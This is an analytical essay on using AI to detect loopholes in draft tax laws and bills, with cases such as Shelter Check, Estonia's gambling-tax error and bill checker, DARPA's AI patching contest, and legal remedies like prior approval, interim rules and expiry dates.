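When the first exploit of a loophole would do too much harm, rule-makers have to find the loophole before the rule takes effect. Drafters have long tried to do this by rereading their work and imagining how someone might abuse it. AI could suggest some of these abuses and help drafters write patches for the loopholes they miss.

### Testing a tax law before it passes

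In *Peracchi*, a 1998 tax case, an American appeals court ended its opinion with a two-paragraph check that it had not approved an exotic tax shelter. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would do this thoroughly. A judge's clerk, a congressional staffer or an IRS lawyer would upload a draft, and the program would look for ways to combine it with existing tax law to save tax. If it found a serious one, the drafter could change the wording before anyone relied on it.

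One example involves two tax breaks that Congress created more than twenty years apart. The first exempted certain export companies from tax. The second, in 1997, was the Roth IRA, a retirement account that grows tax-free. Owners of exporting businesses had their Roth IRAs own export companies, then had the businesses pay those companies large commissions. The businesses deducted the commissions, and the money was not taxed in the accounts. The IRS objected, but an appeals court allowed the plan in 2017 because Congress had enacted both provisions. Congress could have prevented this by adding a sentence to the 1997 law that barred Roth IRAs from owning such companies.

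Rules that look bad for taxpayers need testing too. In 1974 the IRS ruled that a company had a basis of zero in certain shares, which normally means more tax when it sells them. The accounting firm PwC later used that ruling in a scheme to bring foreign profits home tax-free, which worked because the tax on such transfers depended on the basis. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

Testing a draft takes much less computing than searching the whole of tax law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and court decisions, and every scheme combines two of them. A new ruling has to be checked against 100,000 others, but the existing law contains

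$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 99{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \text{ billion pairs.}$$

The legislature can search a bill for loopholes before enacting it, but this advantage doesn't last, because a promoter can easily run the same search on the day the law passes.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues would rather have false alarms than missed schemes, because tax lawyers are good at judging whether a scheme works and bad at thinking of it in advance. But false alarms are expensive to review. In their later tests, o3 accepted nearly all the real strategies as viable, but also a third of the broken ones. If a search of a new bill produced 1,000 candidate schemes, ten of them real, o3 would pass on about ten real schemes and 330 false ones at those rates. At nine hours each, reviewing them would take 3,060 hours, or a week for about 77 lawyers. At $1,000 an hour, that would cost roughly $3 million, which is small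 compared with a $6 billion shelter. But Congress often finishes tax bills in a rush, and the drafters may not have a week.

The 2022 proposal also included a safeguard in case a large accounting firm built such a tool first. Taxpayers would have to report any strategy they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the public. The exception for public tools now looks too wide, because the new straddle plan came from a model available to ordinary ChatGPT users and the duty would not have covered it. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025) says that the plan would probably fail in court and that existing rules probably require taxpayers to report it anyway, but still calls it a wake-up call.

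### What parliaments have tried

No legislature appears to have published results from a full test of this kind by late 2026. Estonia has come closest, after an expensive mistake. In December 2025 its parliament amended the gambling tax, and the 2026 wording included "games of skill" but left out "games of chance". Online casinos therefore owed no tax from January, at a cost of about €2 million a month, according to the newsletter article *From Slip-Up to Solution*. Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, a committee and the president's office had all missed the error.

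Luukas Ilves, the government's former chief information officer, gave Claude and Gemini the law and the amendment and asked whether the two texts were inconsistent. Both models found the mistake at once. He then spent a few hours building Apsakaleidja, a website that checks every draft bill in the Estonian parliament. Officials told him they had already used it to correct new mistakes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, credits the tool with finding the casino error, but Ilves says he built it because of that error.

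This is encouraging, but the evidence comes mostly from the tool's maker, and nobody has published how many errors the tool misses. Ilves admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are pedantic. More importantly, it reads only the draft bills, not existing law, so it would probably miss a scheme like the one with retirement accounts, where each provision is sensible on its own. The casino error was also unusually easy to spot. ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* quotes an MP who pointed out that the same law clearly applies gambling taxes to bets of every type.

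Kazakhstan's parliament has a more ambitious system, AI-Quryltai, which draws on more than 800,000 legal acts. It has modules to find conflicts between laws, detect corruption risks and model a bill's consequences. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* reports that the system was first used on a bill on children's online safety with more than 120 amendments, but gives no figures on how well the checks worked. Italy's lower house is backing a project that checks bills against drafting standards. Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to scan their existing rules with AI, but McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* explains that the aim was to cut regulation by a third. A program told to look for unnecessary rules may recommend deleting a clause that closes a loophole.

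Fratrič and colleagues designed their tax prototype so that a user could describe a new rule in ordinary language, add it to the simulation and search again. This design is closer to what Shelter Check needs, but it depends on the same unreliable translation into code as the rest of their system.

Some legislators use AI to write bills rather than to check them, which can make the problem worse. Lawyers who draft bills for the US Congress say that fixing an AI-written bill takes longer than drafting one (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*), which leaves them less time to look for loopholes. Randy Goebel, a University of Alberta computer scientist who has used AI to write mock legislation, told Castanet that 40 per cent of the errors came from the ambiguity of ordinary language (*Alberta minister reportedly putting together first AI-generated legislation in Canada*).

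### Patches written by AI

Software developers have better evidence, because they can test whether a patch works. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the finalists' systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. The average task cost $152, and the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

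A flaw stays exploitable until customers install the patch, so writing the patch faster removes only part of the delay. Suppose a maintainer takes 14 days to write a fix and the typical customer takes another 43 days to install it. Cutting the writing time to 45 minutes shortens the total by about a quarter, from 57 days to 43.

Even a patch that passes the tests may break something they did not cover, or block one form of the attack and leave another open, as Gemini's patches often did in the SocioHack experiment. On smart contracts, Huang and colleagues' best setup in 2026 wrote a working patch in fewer than a quarter of cases. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its patching agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, with a person reviewing each one first. Maintainers will evidently accept such patches, but the count leaves out failed attempts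 and the work of reviewing.

Schneier is fairly optimistic about new software. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), he says that AI still writes insecure code, but he expects developers to routinely use AI to find and fix flaws. Attackers would then find few easy vulnerabilities in new programs. He also expects people to have AI write small programs for their own use, which are harder to attack because outsiders usually cannot get a copy to study.

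Old software is the main exception. Many internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and industrial controllers have no security team, and some cannot be updated. Schneier is less confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, since a patch has to work with the rest of the system. He suggests that AI could shorten the slowest step in patching by testing updates on a simulated copy of a customer's systems, and that it could also block attacks on machines that nobody can patch.

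He has a similar worry about laws. Even if legislatures learn to test every new statute for loopholes, there will be a transition period in which AI can search the old ones, which were drafted without such tests. A parliament can at least amend any old statute, whereas the maker of an old camera may no longer exist. Lawyers have also searched the most lucrative parts of tax law for decades, so many of the easy exploits there are already known. The greater danger may be in rules about small sums, such as fees, benefits and parking, where hardly anyone could afford to hire a lawyer to look for loopholes.

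### Who has the advantage

If rule-makers and the people they regulate can use the same models, the outcome depends on each side's other advantages, none of which holds in every case. Rule-makers decide what people may do, when a rule takes effect and who has to prove what. The people they regulate can adopt new tools without a procurement process, keep their plans private and, in some fields, profit from a single success.

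| Advantage | A case where it holds | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-makers choose the terrain | India capped positions in index options | Nobody can edit most published smart contracts |
| Rule-makers choose the timetable | The Son of BOSS regulations reached back to 1999 | Publishing a software patch starts a race |
| Rule-makers set the burden of proof | American taxpayers generally have to prove their deductions | Prosecutors had to prove what Sarao intended |
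| The regulated adopt tools faster | One Estonian built a bill checker before parliament did | Mozilla searched Firefox with a model that few attackers could use |
| The regulated act in private | Son of BOSS investors scattered their losses across their returns | Drug companies list their patents publicly |
| The regulated need only one success | A thief empties a smart contract | The IRS can challenge every return that uses a shelter |

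Rule-makers seem to have the greatest advantage when people must go through something they control, such as an exchange, a tax return or an approval office, and the least when the exploit happens on somebody else's machine and the gains can disappear at once. Tax authorities are therefore better placed than their slow patches suggest, as long as they can find the loophole's users before the time limit expires.

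A government could also try to gain an advantage by reserving the strongest models for its own drafters, which would help most with loopholes that only those models can find. But a small open model recovered most of the deleted patches in the SocioHack experiment, and people can keep using open models whatever a government decides.

Rule-making is also divided among institutions that can obstruct one another. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Schler (2025), in *The State of the Federal Income Tax System*, explains that this affects tax patches unevenly, because taxpayers can sue over a regulation that is too strict, but nobody has the right to sue over one that is too generous. The Treasury therefore faces little risk when it corrects drafting errors that hurt taxpayers, but its corrections of errors that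 help them may not survive in court.

His example concerns carried interest. In 2017 Congress made it harder for fund managers to get the lower capital-gains rate, but exempted partnership interests held by a "corporation". Read literally, the exemption covers S corporations, whose owners personally pay the tax on the company's profits, so a manager could avoid the new restriction by setting one up. The Treasury closed the gap with a regulation, but Schler thinks it is unclear whether the regulation is valid. An AI system could have found this loophole before the vote, but it could not have given the Treasury the power to fix it afterwards.

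### Remedies that do not wait for an exploit

Rule-makers can already act before anyone finds an exploit, or limit how long a bad rule lasts. Each method has drawbacks, and AI could reduce some more than others.

Prior approval means that nobody may act until an official agrees. Congress used it in the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to stop a cycle of patching, in which American courts struck down one method of keeping Black citizens from voting and some Southern states adopted another. The Act required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing any voting rule, so a new method could do no harm while officials examined it.

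The drawback was that officials had to review many harmless changes. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court noted that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2 per cent of proposed changes in the first decade but only 0.16 per cent, or about one in 625, in the decade before Congress renewed the system in 2006. The low rate could mean that the system was no longer needed or that it was deterring people from proposing harmful changes. The Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed approval, which ended the system in practice.

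AI could identify the harmless requests in minutes and remove much of the delay. But applicants would still need permission, and the objection to that mattered more to the Court. Prior approval makes most sense where people already accept it, as they do for medicines, or where the first mistake could be irreversible.

Another remedy is an interim rule, which takes effect first and lets the public comment afterwards. The 2003 regulations against Son of BOSS worked this way, and the final version came 23 months later. The US Commerce Department did the same in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China. By November the chip-maker Nvidia was offering a chip for China that transferred data just slowly enough to stay under the limit. The department closed that gap in October 2023, so the patch took a year even though acting first had saved time on the original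 rule.

Interim rules are hard on people who must obey them before they can point out mistakes. AI could reduce the need for such rules by speeding up ordinary consultation. Stokel-Walker reports that when Britain reviewed its water industry, a government tool named Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. But people can also use AI to write responses in bulk. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests limiting each citizen to one response, which would stop mass filing but require people to prove who they are.

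An expiry date forces the rule-maker to look at a rule again. The SEC's 2010 trial of trading halts had an expiry date, which the SEC extended several times before it adopted a better design. That worked because regulators and exchanges wanted to learn from the trial. Before each renewal, AI could help them by collecting evidence on how people had used a rule.

Congress's experience with tax cuts is less encouraging. Most major tax bills now pass through budget reconciliation, which avoids the 60-vote requirement in the Senate but does not allow a bill to lose revenue after the budget period, normally ten years. Legislators therefore give tax cuts expiry dates. Schler describes how they got round this limit in 2025. If a tax cut costs $100 billion a year, for example, Congress can pass it for two years at a stated cost of $200 billion, then make it permanent and count the extension as free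 because it only continues current policy. The 2025 law loses about $3.4 trillion over ten years by the usual method but raises $380 billion by the new one.

The expiry dates still did harm because companies could not count on the tax breaks, and every deadline brought work for lobbyists and donations for the legislators in charge. Using AI to make reviews cheaper would not make companies confident about a law that may lapse in three years.

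The last remedy is to set a broad standard and let a regulator rule on it quickly. Britain's Takeover Panel, which supervises bids for public companies, requires bidders to follow the spirit of its code as well as the wording, and it can rule while a bid is still under way. In the *Datafin* case of 1986, the Court of Appeal indicated that judges would normally review the Panel's decisions only after the bid, so companies have little to gain from suing to cause delay. Bidders can also ask the Panel's staff about a plan in advance, which reduces uncertainty about what the standard allows. But a company with a good complaint may win in court too late to save its bid. The approach would also be much harder to apply to millions of tax returns, because it depends on a manageable number of cases.

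AI might make standards more predictable by estimating how a judge would decide. A small business could then get a rough answer without hiring a lawyer, but a promoter could also submit a thousand variations of a scheme to the same program until it predicted that a judge would allow one. The more reliable the predictions, the more a standard would work like a rule, with a boundary that people could find by testing. Judges would need to remain free to disagree with the program, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

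### What AI does not speed up

In the United States, finding errors in tax law is often easier than getting Congress to fix them. Congress's tax staff identified more than 70 places in the 2017 tax act that might need correction. The chairman of the House tax committee proposed 90 pages of fixes in 2019. Schler writes that by August 2025 Congress had done almost nothing about them.

Such corrections used to be routine. Now one party usually passes a tax law alone, and the other has no reason to help repair it. The majority cannot easily repair it alone, since reconciliation generally excludes technical corrections if any senator objects. The longer an accidental tax break lasts, the more people rely on it and resist its repeal. A model that found 700 errors instead of 70 would give Congress more corrections to disagree about. Estonia corrected its gambling tax in February 2026, soon after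 the error came to light, because hardly anyone defended the error.

People also have to accept that rule-makers have the right to make the rules. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, told its members that AI can help draft amendments but that elected representatives must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Taking that responsibility takes time, because members should understand the clauses they are responsible for. Governments also lack public trust in their use of AI. In an August 2025 survey cited by Stokel-Walker, only 29 per cent of British people trusted their government to use it accurately and fairly.

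Skipping the required procedure can delay a patch. American judges can strike down a regulation if the agency did not follow that procedure, and Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that rules written hastily with AI may be open to such challenges. An agency that loses has to start again, and the loophole may stay open in the meantime.

Procedure also protects people who relied on the law as it stood, even when the law was wrong. Estonia knew exactly what its mistake was, how to fix it and who had benefited, but the new wording was not due to take effect until 1 March, two months after the tax had lapsed (Focus Gaming News, *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*). *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (SBC News, 2026) puts the money at risk at around €4 million and reports that the country looked to casinos to make up the missing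 revenue through voluntary payments, since they did not legally owe it.
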